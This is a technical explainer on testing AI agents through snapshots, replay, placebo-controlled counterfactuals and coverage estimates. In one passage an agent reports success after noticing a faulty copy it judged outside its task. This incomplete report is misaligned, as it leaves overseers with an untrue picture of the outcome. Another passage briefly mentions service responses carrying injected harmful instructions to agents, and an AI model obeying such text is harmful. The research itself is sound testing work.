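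The true problem may be smaller, because the judge did not read the rest of the conversation and could have rejected a harmless message that only answered the agent's last question. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, two people with customer-service expertise read 194 complete conversations and found only four with a simulator error that could prevent a correct agent from succeeding. This suggests that ordinary simulators rarely make such errors, but those conversations contained no messages written to challenge the agent in DIVERT's way.

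The annotators counted invented verification details as critical errors, and the insurance number in the cancelled reservation may well have been invented. The test was still fair because the agent could check the airline's record. For each failed branch, a tester should likewise ask what the agent should have done after receiving the message, given what it could find out.

### What a snapshot must contain

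DIVERT saves far more than the conversation. The table lists each part of a complete snapshot and what could go wrong in the airline task without it.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agent's context | The agent asks for the booking code again |
| The simulator's context | The customer contradicts what she said earlier |
| Databases and files | The flight is already on Sunday because an earlier branch moved it |
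| Running programs and their memory | The lookup tool returns a cached booking from another branch |
| Progress through the run | The agent gets a new allowance of steps |
| Position in the random-number stream | A tool that worked in the original run now times out |

Many coding agents save much less than a full snapshot. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), SWE-agent and OpenHands, two widely used harnesses, reset their files with Git, a version-control program. Git undoes edits to the files it tracks but leaves running programs as they were, so the two no longer match. To show the harm such gaps can cause, Graviet and Shah built a task that kept part of the agent's progress in a database outside the code repository. New agents finished the task in 4 of 5 attempts when they started from a full snapshot, and in none of 5 when they started from a saved set of code changes.

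A test that branches from the middle of a run needs to restore the agent's context as well as its environment. *Planarian* (2026), a system that saves and restores agents' environments, deliberately leaves the context unchanged when it rolls back the environment, so that the agent remembers what it has already tried. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, but it would invalidate a test branch, because the airline agent would remember a customer reply that never happened on the new path.

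A snapshot must also record the program's position in its random-number sequence, which is easy to overlook. A program's random numbers normally come from a fixed sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. Suppose a simulated tool times out whenever the next number is below 0.20, and the sequence begins 0.61, 0.45, 0.85, 0.07. If the original run has used three numbers by the time of the snapshot, its next tool call draws 0.07 and times out. A run restored with the same seed but without the position starts again at 0.61, and the call succeeds.

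Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce AI Research measured this effect in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). They took snapshots at 24 points in a benchmark whose tools fail at random and compared each restored run with the live run it was supposed to match. A fixed script chose the actions, so any difference came from the environment. The table shows how many of the 24 restored runs diverged.

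| How they recreated the state | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Replay every earlier action with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Restore a byte-identical snapshot with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| Restore the snapshot and the position in the random-number stream | 0 | 0 |

Comparing restored copies with one another would have missed the error. When the researchers restored five copies of each snapshot with the same seed, all five matched at every point because they restarted the random-number sequence at the same wrong place. Detecting the error requires comparing a restored run with the original run, or with one rebuilt by replay. DIVERT's list of saved items includes the seed but not the position in the sequence, which would not be enough if the tools failed at random.

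The divergence never changed the final grade in this experiment, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. It is still unknown whether a language model would behave differently enough to change the outcome.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a second problem in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. When they copied the saved database files back into place, the program kept using the version in its memory and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the saved data.

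Restoring a run from a perfect snapshot doesn't guarantee that a hosted model will give the same reply again. In a small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by another company, and none of the four repeated calls gave the same reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. A difference between one original run and one branch may therefore be due to sampling.

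The remedy is to continue from the same snapshot many times, as *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does. It saves the environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. Each continuation gets the recorded messages, the unused part of the step budget and a fresh seed. To check the method, the study also continues runs from step 0 and tests whether they succeed about as often as ordinary runs. A tester can also use this technique to help find which of an agent's actions caused a failure, by replacing an action instead of a customer message.

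### What a snapshot cannot undo

A snapshot covers only what the tester controls. If the airline agent sends a real confirmation e-mail and the tester then restores an earlier state, the customer still has the e-mail. If the agent charges a real card after the branch point, each branch that repeats this step charges the card again.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, describe how restoring a checkpoint can also mislead the agent. In their example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored workspace contains no trace of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay L too. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of past authorisations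 that the agent cannot edit and that restoring a checkpoint does not erase. They also give an algorithm that uses this record to decide whether a restore is safe, and they checked the algorithm's core with a proof assistant. They support their approach with proofs and small tests, not trials with live agents.

The request IDs from the previous section don't automatically prevent a restored agent from repeating a purchase. The agent may write a slightly different request, and if the harness sends it with a new ID, the payment service treats it as a new purchase. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, identifies such repeated requests as a risk of restoring. It also found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back.

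In practice, testers can replace e-mail and payment tools with imitations whose data is part of the snapshot. Someone must check separately that the imitations behave like the real services. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives live production databases and server clusters as examples of systems that are hard to imitate or copy.

### The order in which parallel agents act

In one possible run, another customer buys the last Sunday seat while the agent is still talking. When several agents work on the same data, the order of events can matter at almost every step, and each choice of who acts next is a branch point.

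*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a flight agent that reads that a trip starts on June 14 and spends several seconds composing a reservation. Meanwhile, the customer changes the date to June 21 through another agent. The flight agent then books June 14, which is correct given what it had read but out of date.

Such conflicts are well known in databases, but agents leave much more time for them to occur. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model may think for seconds or minutes between reading data and changing it, while a tool call usually takes milliseconds. They also describe the lost update, in which two agents read the same file and change different parts of it, and the second agent to save overwrites the first agent's changes.

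Lyu and colleagues recorded a subtler case on a live server cluster. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong software version. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of these services, using the version the service was running. A listed the services before B created the copy, and B read the version before A repaired the service. Both agents reported success, but the new copy had the faulty version. A saw the copy in its final check but decided it was outside its task.

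Each agent has two steps that matter here, so the steps can occur in six orders. The third row is the order that Lyu and colleagues recorded. The other rows show what would happen if both agents behaved as they did in the recorded run.

| Order of steps | Version in the new copy |
|---|---|
| A lists, A repairs, B reads, B creates | Correct |
| A lists, B reads, A repairs, B creates | Faulty |
| A lists, B reads, B creates, A repairs | Faulty |
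| B reads, A lists, A repairs, B creates | Faulty |
| B reads, A lists, B creates, A repairs | Faulty |
| B reads, B creates, A lists, A repairs | Correct |

The result is correct only when one agent finishes before the other starts, so testing the agents one after the other would never reveal the problem.

A tester could force a particular order by holding back each tool call until its turn, using a program in the same position as a fault injector. Controlled concurrency testing already does this for threads. According to *REINS*, testers either work through the possible orders systematically or sample them at random in a way that guarantees a minimum chance of finding certain bugs. Trying every order is realistic only for short tasks, since two agents making 20 tool calls each have about 138 billion possible orders. Many of these differ only in the order of calls that don't affect each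 other, so a tester can concentrate on reordering calls that touch the same data. With agents, the set of possible orders can also change during the run, because an agent that reads a different value may choose different calls afterwards.

Researchers have done very little of this testing so far. Yang and colleagues say that existing benchmarks for groups of agents "largely ignore concurrency-specific failure modes," and Khan makes a similar complaint. Khan used a model checker, which searches the possible orders of operations for one that breaks a rule, but on abstract models with two agents, at most two shared values and at most four operations. He also reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using one of the project's own tests.

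The available failure rates come from situations built to produce conflicts. In Lyu and colleagues' ten workloads, where agents competed for the same data, runs without coordination passed only 13% of trials. In Khan's sessions with live models, agents acted on outdated data 1%, 35% or 100% of the time, depending on the workload, but he designed the 1% and 100% workloads to give extreme results. These rates show that the order of actions can matter a great deal when agents conflict, but not how often agents conflict in ordinary use.

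Replay tools don't yet provide a way to explore different paths. The tool in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) records the order of several agents' model and tool calls without affecting it, so that developers can replay the run in that order, but it doesn't try new orders. More generally, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) finds that current testing frameworks offer limited support for controlling or replaying the random parts of a run.

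A team that runs agents in parallel can still try a simpler version by hand, by pausing one agent between reading and writing, letting the other finish its task, then resuming the first. Doing this once for each agent takes two runs, and either run would have produced the faulty copy in the server example.

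## How can changing one decision show what caused a failure?

Finding a failing run is often easier than explaining it. Suppose the airline agent moves the customer to Sunday without charging the $75 fee. The transcript shows that the agent looked up the booking, skipped the fare rule, was told by the customer that a colleague had waived the fee, changed the flight and confirmed. Any of these steps might have caused the failure. With a snapshot, the tester can return to one step, change it and see whether the agent still fails.

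### Why reading the transcript is not enough

The more common approach is to give the transcript to a person or a language model and ask which step caused the failure. But a transcript records only what happened, and identifying a cause requires knowing what would have happened if the step had been different. If the agent skipped the fare rule in every failed run, the skip looks like the cause, but the agent may skip it just as often in runs that succeed because the ticket has no change fee.

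Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a misleading figure of this kind in a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried the harmful instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried them in 84.6% of the labelled test cases, so the first figure does not by itself show that agents trust such services too much. Adjusting for the type of attack and the targeted behaviour gave an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show a difference in either direction.

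Some labelling methods look for the error that caused a failure only by reading the record of the run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a language model to identify the error without which the run could have succeeded, but does not test the answer by removing that error. The prompt also includes an instruction to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, so the answer depends partly on that convention.

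Labeling conventions can dominate the results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested the rule of always blaming the last step. On three sets of τ-bench failures by Llama 3.1 agents, this rule matched the label 67% to 96% of the time without using the transcript. In most of these runs, the agent had given up while the goal was still achievable. No single action had ruined the task, so the labels marked the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last one.

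Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for a step that had made the goal impossible to reach. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B (36% of the airline failures and 2% of the retail ones). In those 66 failures, always blaming the last step did little better than guessing. The share of failures with such a step varies a lot between agents and tasks, and was 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks.

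A judge may read a run correctly and still disagree with the labels if it defines the decisive step differently. Mistral-Small-24B matched 41% of the labels on one airline set, and 85% after Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step. Human annotators agree with one another fairly well, but they could easily agree on the same wrong cause because they read the same transcripts. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators picked the same step in 74% of 536 failures.

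### Replacing one action, with a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by trying it out:

1. Restore the agent and its environment to the state just before step *t*.
2. Execute a replacement action, *a*′, and show the agent its result.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own *k* times, and count the successes.
4. Restore the same state, execute the agent's original action, *a*ₜ, and let it continue another *k* times.
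5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

They call the difference causal repair:

*ρ*(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

*Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *k* is 5. The second term is the paired placebo, which, like a sugar pill in a drug trial, shows what happens under the same procedure without the treatment. An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try regardless of what was changed, because it samples all its later decisions again. Without the placebo, these chance successes would be counted as evidence for the diagnosis.

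If 4 of 5 continuations succeed after the replacement and 1 of 5 succeeds after the original action, the repair is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, or 60 percentage points. These numbers come from a real case in which an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was handling compensation for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each read the 44-step transcript and proposed one change.

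| Diagnosing model | Replacement | Succeeded after replacement | Succeeded after original | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | Step 43: send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
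| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini's replacement did harm. The agent had refunded the right amount, and it often completed the task when it repeated that refund and continued. This is probably because it then wrote a new email, whereas the placebo at step 43 resends the faulty email.

Five continuations from each version of the decision are too few to prove much about one failure. If the replacement made no difference, a gap at least as large as 4 of 5 against 1 of 5 would arise about 21% of the time by Fisher's exact test. A single continuation from each is even weaker evidence. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains coding agents on such comparisons, warns that one pair of continuations does not establish what an action contributed.

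### Thirteen models, 62 failures

Canale and Soulis built their benchmark in October 2026 from a simulated back office that handles refunds, recalls and inventory. They wanted failures that repeat, so they kept a run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then replayed the agent's own action at its first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and dropped the run if more than one of five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

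Each of 13 models read all 62 transcripts. The models were told that each run had failed but not why. A model could name one step and one replacement action. The benchmark discarded or shortened free text so that the model could not pass instructions to the agent.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model diagnoses best. Changing a model's settings could matter as much as changing the model, since Haiku scored +47.4 when allowed to reason for longer. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these may need more than one correction.

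In the placebo test, Canale and Soulis restored a random step and repeated the agent's own action, and 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the runs. The agents succeeded in only 3.5% of continuations from their first irreversible step, so a failure that looks stable from one point in a run may not be stable from another. An earlier starting point probably gives the agent a chance to redo its research.

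Always choosing the last step did very well against labels but does badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose the step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one. The last step is sometimes the right choice. In the 117 cases where a model chose it freely, the agent then succeeded 90% of the time, because most of these failed runs were missing just one action at the end.

Agreement with other models was also a poor guide to repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often, choosing the other models' favoured step in 87% of the failures, but it ranked eighth on repair.

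The 62 failures are a narrow sample because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of them and all the agents that failed were small models. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 first attempts, they found three failures that repeated, and all three usually disappeared under replay.

This selection would discard many of the hidden failures that path exploration is meant to find, because they happen only occasionally. A tester can still study such a failure by restoring the state just before the mistake. The placebo then repeats the mistake every time, so the agent can't avoid the failure just by making a better choice at that step.

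### The step that commits the agent to failure

A tester may not have a replacement in mind. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, redraws the agent's decision instead, by asking the same model again from the same state. His tool treats a run as a structural causal model, a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on earlier ones. The run is

*τ* = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), ..., (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

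where *s*₀ is the starting state, each *a* is an action sampled from the model, each *o* is a tool's result and *y* is the outcome. An intervention changes one variable by hand and lets everything after it follow the usual rules. Besides redrawing an action, the tool can force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the agent's history or switch to a different model.

Redrawing a decision has a side effect, because the agent also makes all later decisions again. Suppose the airline agent skips the fare rule in one of every five runs and never charges the fee when it has skipped the rule. Starting from a run in which it skipped the rule, the tester would find something like this:

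| First step redrawn | Continuations that fail |
|---|---|
| Look up the booking | 20% |
| Skip the fare rule | 20% |
| Change the flight for free | 100% |
| Confirm the change | 100% |

The recorded run failed, so redrawing the lookup appears to lower the chance of failure by 80 points, although nothing was wrong with the lookup. Redrawing it helps only because the agent gets another chance to check the fare rule. To avoid blaming the lookup, Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, that is the step where the agent skipped the fare rule. He calls it the point of commitment, since redrawing a later decision no longer prevents the failure.

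Neighbouring rows also provide a placebo. Redrawing from the flight change keeps the skipped fare rule and resamples everything after it, so it serves as the placebo for that skip. The jump from 20% to 100% between those rows therefore measures the effect of the skip.

The point of commitment is the last chance to rescue the run, which may come well after the mistake. If the agent occasionally notices the missing payment just before it confirms, the rule could place the point of commitment at the confirmation. Whether it does depends on how many continuations the tester runs. If the agent notices one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that it won't notice in any of ten continuations.

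### Sharing credit between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. For example, the airline agent might forget the fee and then skip a final check that would have caught the omission. Correcting either step would prevent the failure, so examining the steps one at a time assigns most of the blame to each, and the shares add up to more than 100%.

Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. The method adds the steps in every possible order and averages how much adding each one raises the chance of failure. He tested this on an artificial model whose outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. The correct total in his example is 0.91, which implies that each step has a 0.3 chance of going wrong when redrawn.

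| Steps kept as they happened | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| First only | 0.30 |
| Second only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Adding the first step before the second raises the chance of failure by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. Adding it after the second raises the chance by 0.70, from 0.30 to 1.00. The first step's average contribution is therefore 0.455. The second step's is the same, so together they account for the full increase of 0.91. Shah's tool estimated contributions of 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about zero for a third step that played no part in the failure. Its estimates totaled 0.909.

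This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. All of Shah's validation used synthetic models with known answers, so it doesn't show how well the method explains failures of real agents. Keeping one step while redrawing another always makes sense in his artificial model, but it may not in a real run. For example, if the agent looks up a different booking on the second try, forcing it to repeat its original flight change creates a situation that no agent would have reached.

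The amount of computation also grows quickly with the length of the run. A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible combinations of steps to keep, so the tool samples only some of the orders. Each combination it tests also needs several continuations.

### What a single success overstates

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a more generous rule. A language model proposes up to three small corrections for each step of a failed run. If any of them turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible:

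CRS = max(*Y*₁, *Y*₂, *Y*₃)

The causal responsibility score (CRS) takes the best result without subtracting a placebo, whereas ReplayRCA averages over continuations and subtracts one. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding from some step onwards, whatever it does at that step. Three attempts will include at least one success 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the step would be wrongly blamed almost half the time.

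A successful correction may also fix an error that the step did not cause. In an arithmetic problem, for example, a good rewrite of a late step can redo earlier calculations that went wrong. In a follow-up test on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, Bonagiri and colleagues generated five corrections for each of 825 steps from 100 failed runs. At least two corrections worked for 615 of these steps, or about six steps per run. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps.

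Showing the answer to the model that writes the corrections could make this worse. The prompt includes the correct answer but tells the model not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of corrections that worked on a set of hard search questions fell from 63% to 41%, though this comparison included only 21 runs. On GSM8K, removing it made almost no difference.

For three of the four benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed, without an agent continuing the run. A manual check of a sample upheld 91% of the scored repairs on one search benchmark and 86% on the other. The fourth, a programming benchmark, executed the corrected code.

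Bonagiri and colleagues report a precision of 68% to 84% for the steps they flagged. Taken literally, their formula for precision would always give 100%, because it counts a flagged step as correct if some correction worked, and a step is flagged only if some correction worked. The lower figures presumably come from testing the corrections again, in which case the corrections for 16% to 32% of the flagged steps failed when retested.

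The corrections can still be useful. *CausalFlow* reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, and a developer who needs one working repair may not care why it works. But on the programming benchmark, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole solution repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for *CausalFlow*, although the rewrites were larger and didn't pinpoint a particular mistake.

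### Deleting one document at a time

The same experiment can test the effect of something the agent read. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a search agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, an old and small model. The agent answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, kept the earlier part of the run and let the agent continue.

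One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early search returned a passage that gave her name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The passage couldn't answer the question, but the agent used the name in its next search. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence.

They scored each document's deletion by how much it changed the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. Across 23,322 deletions, this score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document helped a model that read only that document. In 35.7% of cases, the document didn't help on its own, but deleting it made the run worse.

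That percentage probably overstates how many documents the agent needed. The researchers continued each altered run only once and had no placebo. Deleting a document made the final answer very slightly better on average, although individual answers became much better or much worse. If many of those changes were noise, about a third of deletions could look harmful by chance, and the score would not correlate with anything. The researchers ran the agent at temperature 0, but this noise is still possible because removing any paragraph changes the model's input and can change the rest of the run.

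A useful control would be to replace an irrelevant paragraph with another of the same length, several times per run. This would show how much the agent's behavior changes when it loses no useful information.

Another result supports the Hawaii explanation more directly. Names that were more common in the relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. The agent seems to pick up useful names and search for them, but names from bridge documents were not clearly more likely to appear in its next search than those from other helpful documents.

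### Cause, repair and fix

These experiments answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. In the airline run with the false waiver, they might come out like this:

| Question | What to test | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the failure? | Remove one suspected cause and compare with a placebo | Without the customer's claim, the agent charges the fee |
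| What would repair this run? | Replace one action and compare with a placebo | Charge $75 before changing the flight |
| What should the developer fix? | Change the prompt, tool or harness and test many new runs | Make the flight-change tool require a payment or a recorded waiver |

To test a suspected cause, the tester has to change that cause and nothing else. Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest several ways to edit the agent's history without changing its environment, such as removing an error, inserting one, or attributing the same text to a different source. They cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own reasoning. Editing only the history can make it contradict the environment. If the tester deletes the free flight change from the agent's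 context but leaves the customer booked on Sunday, the agent faces a Sunday booking with no record of how it came about.

A change that repairs a run can come long after the step that caused the failure. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Their score counts either reading the policy or refunding the right amount as a valid repair. They say that this does not identify the root cause. That may not matter to an operator who wants to rescue the run.

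*Repair or Resample?* offers some evidence that intervening at a particular step helps repair failures. Restarting a failed task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of failures in three attempts. Replaying the run up to a suspicious step and intervening there repaired 20.2% in one attempt. According to Canale and Soulis, the study had no paired placebo, so part of the gain could come from the restart. In the study's plain reruns, 32% did not reproduce the recorded failure, but most of those still failed in some other way, so the disappearance of a symptom does not show that the run was repaired.

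The developer needs a fix that also works on future runs. In CrewAI issue 668, supplying the missing `coworker` argument would have repaired the run, but the harness would still have crashed the next time a model left it out. In 17 of ReplayRCA's failures, the agent never opened an image that held information it needed. Even a diagnosing model that couldn't read images could often repair such a run by making the agent open the image. The developer would probably do better to change the agent's instructions, or have the tool attach the image automatically, and then rerun both the failed tasks and those that used to succeed.

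## What do the tested paths say about the untested ones?

Suppose the airline's developers make the flight-change tool require a payment, rerun all their tests and see no failures. The agent may be reliable now, or the tests may keep sending it down the same few paths. To help tell which is true, the developers can measure coverage, the share of a defined set of behaviours that the tests have exercised. Coverage doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in use, so they also need an estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of error.

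### What testers can count

Coverage is a fraction, so the tester has to decide what to count.

| What to count | Airline example | What full coverage can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of conditions in the harness code | The check "does this reply contain a tool call?" has come out both true and false | The model chooses the wrong tool |
| Links between agents and tools | The booking agent has called the flight-change tool | The call has the wrong date |
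| Whole decision paths | Lookup, fare check, change, confirmation | The agent quotes the wrong fee on that path |

A program has a fixed number of conditions and a workflow has a fixed number of declared links, so a tester can list the ones that remain untested. Nobody can list every path of an open-ended agent, so measuring path coverage requires estimating the total number of paths. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, and each project relies on its own judgement.

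### Harness code that depends on the model's output

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly developers test the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents, including OpenHands, Aider and OpenClaw. It focused on code that depends on the model's output, where the agent-reactive bugs occur. To find this code, a program traced every value that comes from a model call and marked the code it could affect. On average, the marked code made up 22% of a project's lines but 32% of its branches, probably because parsing a reply and choosing what to do with it takes many decisions.

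The developers' own tests ran 44% of these lines on average, with 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, and 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Xiong and colleagues then sampled 700 conditions from this code and checked whether the tests had exercised every outcome of each. The table shows four of the six groups.

| What the condition controls | Conditions | Every outcome tested |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tool calls | 165 | 63 (38%) |
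| Handling tool results | 87 | 16 (18%) |
| Recovering from errors | 51 | 9 (18%) |
| Coordinating steps and agents | 98 | 14 (14%) |
| All six groups | 700 | 179 (26%) |

The tests never reached half of the 700 conditions. Error-handling code is among the least tested, so fault injection is likely to send an agent into code its developers have never run.

Tool calls are easier to test than error recovery because each tool has a written list of arguments, which a developer can vary. To test error recovery, the developer has to recreate a believable history of earlier steps. Kimi Code has reusable helpers for this, including fake models that produce valid sequences of replies and small local servers that imitate the model provider. The other projects also use fake models, but OpenClaw's developers, for example, rebuild much of the setup for each test.

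A test can also run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. Xiong and colleagues used mutation testing, in which a program plants small faults in the code and counts how many of them make at least one test fail. The developers' tests caught 34% of the planted faults on average. About 38% were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but no test failed.

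### Links between agents and tools

Some products divide the work among several agents that hand customers to one another. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) extracts this structure from the program and measures how much of it the tests have used. In one of its examples, an airline service from OpenAI's agent toolkit, a triage agent passes each customer to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats.

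| Criterion | What a test has to show | Items in this workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The seat-booking agent takes part in a run | 3 |
| Allowed tools | The seat-booking agent calls the seat-update tool | 2 |
| Restricted tools | The question-answering agent refuses, redirects or attempts a seat change when a customer asks for one | 4 |
| Delegation | The triage agent hands a customer to the seat-booking agent | 4 |

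The score for each criterion is the share of its items that at least one test has shown. A restriction counts only if a test has pushed the agent to break it and the result was recorded. The fact that the question-answering agent has never changed a seat proves little if no customer has asked it to.

To test a link, a language model writes a customer message that should trigger it without naming the agent or tool. If the link doesn't appear in the log, the model rewrites the message, up to five attempts. In one workflow, an assistant should hand customers who prefer Spanish to a Spanish-speaking agent. It answered the first three messages itself, one of them in English, and handed the customer over on the fourth. The link counts as covered, although a customer might well call the first three replies a bug.

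Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested ten workflows once each with GPT-4.1 mini, which was already an old model. The tests triggered about 70% of the allowed tool links and 75% of the delegation links, but the exact counts are unclear because the paper's figures conflict. For tool links, the abstract gives 54 of 75 and the results section gives 45 of 65. For delegation links, the abstract gives a total of 48 and the list of workflows has 41. The tests also led agents to make a forbidden call for 23 of the 248 restrictions.

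These scores are more useful separately than combined. The ten workflows have 403 items, so a suite that tested every restriction but no allowed tool or delegation link would still cover at least 62% of them. The tests also used mock tools that only recorded calls, so a covered link shows that the right agent called the right tool, but not that the call had the right effect.

### Does higher coverage reveal more bugs?

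A test can't reveal a bug in code it never runs, so some connection is inevitable. How strong it is for agents remains unclear.

The best evidence so far comes from HarnessTester, a tool Xiong and colleagues built to write tests for untested model-dependent code. It helps a language model construct realistic fake replies and histories. In two hours per project, it raised line coverage of this code by an average of 26 percentage points. Without that help, the gain was about half as large.

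Of 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had missed, HarnessTester found 43, the version without that help found 15, and the best general-purpose test generators found 2. Coverage and bugs found rose together, but more realistic setups could explain both. Each tool also received the bug's location in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how many bugs a suite finds by covering more code.

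In another experiment, which allows a rough comparison between projects, they ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from the latest version of each agent and counted the real bugs it found. It found only 5 in Kimi Code, where developers had tested 93% of the model-dependent lines, compared with 15 in OpenClaw (57% tested), 7 in GPT Researcher (11%) and 16 in RD-Agent (5%). These counts also depend on which functions the researchers picked and how well the tool analyzed them, so they are weak evidence either way.

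One of the new bugs shows how a test suite can cover every branch and still miss an error. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, replaces passwords with placeholders before it saves a record of a run. The code for lists masks text items, searches dictionaries, and leaves everything else unchanged, including lists inside the list. A password in an inner list therefore stayed in the saved file. A test with an ordinary number in the list would run the same branch and pass.

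*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) goes further and proposes that higher coverage finds more faults. It promises experimental support for this, but the experiment it refers to reports tokens, costs and response times, and has no data on faults.

### Estimating the number of unseen paths

AgentAssay is a test framework whose measures include path coverage, the number of distinct paths observed divided by the estimated total. It defines a path as the sequence of actions in a run, together with the tool used at each step.

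For the total, Bhardwaj borrows the Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have caught. If *d* is the number of distinct paths, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice, then

estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose the airline agent has taken 40 distinct paths, 20 of them once and 10 twice. The estimated total is 40 + 20² / (2 × 10) = 60 paths, so about 20 remain unseen and path coverage is 40/60, or 67%.

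The formula is easiest to understand if all *N* paths are equally likely and each occurs λ times on average. The expected numbers of paths seen zero times, once and twice are then *N*e^−λ, *N*λe^−λ and *N*λ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives *N*e^−λ, the expected number of unseen paths. Real paths are not equally likely, so the estimate tends to be too low, because very rare paths hardly ever show up. It is safer to read 60 as "probably at least 60".

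The coverage figure can also fall when testing finds a new path. If the next run takes one, there will be 41 distinct paths, 21 of them seen only once, so the estimated total rises to 63 and coverage drops from 67% to 65%. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and shows that the effect shrinks with more runs.

The number of unseen paths doesn't show how often customers will encounter them. A related method, the Good–Turing estimate, approximates the chance that the next run takes a new path by dividing the number of paths seen once by the number of runs. If the 40 paths came from 200 runs and 20 of them were seen once, that chance is about 20/200, or 10%.

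The definition of a different path also matters. Under this definition, an agent that repeats a lookup has taken a new path, even if nothing else changes. The definition ignores the tools' arguments, so booking Monday instead of Sunday counts as the same path.

### Why steered runs break the estimate

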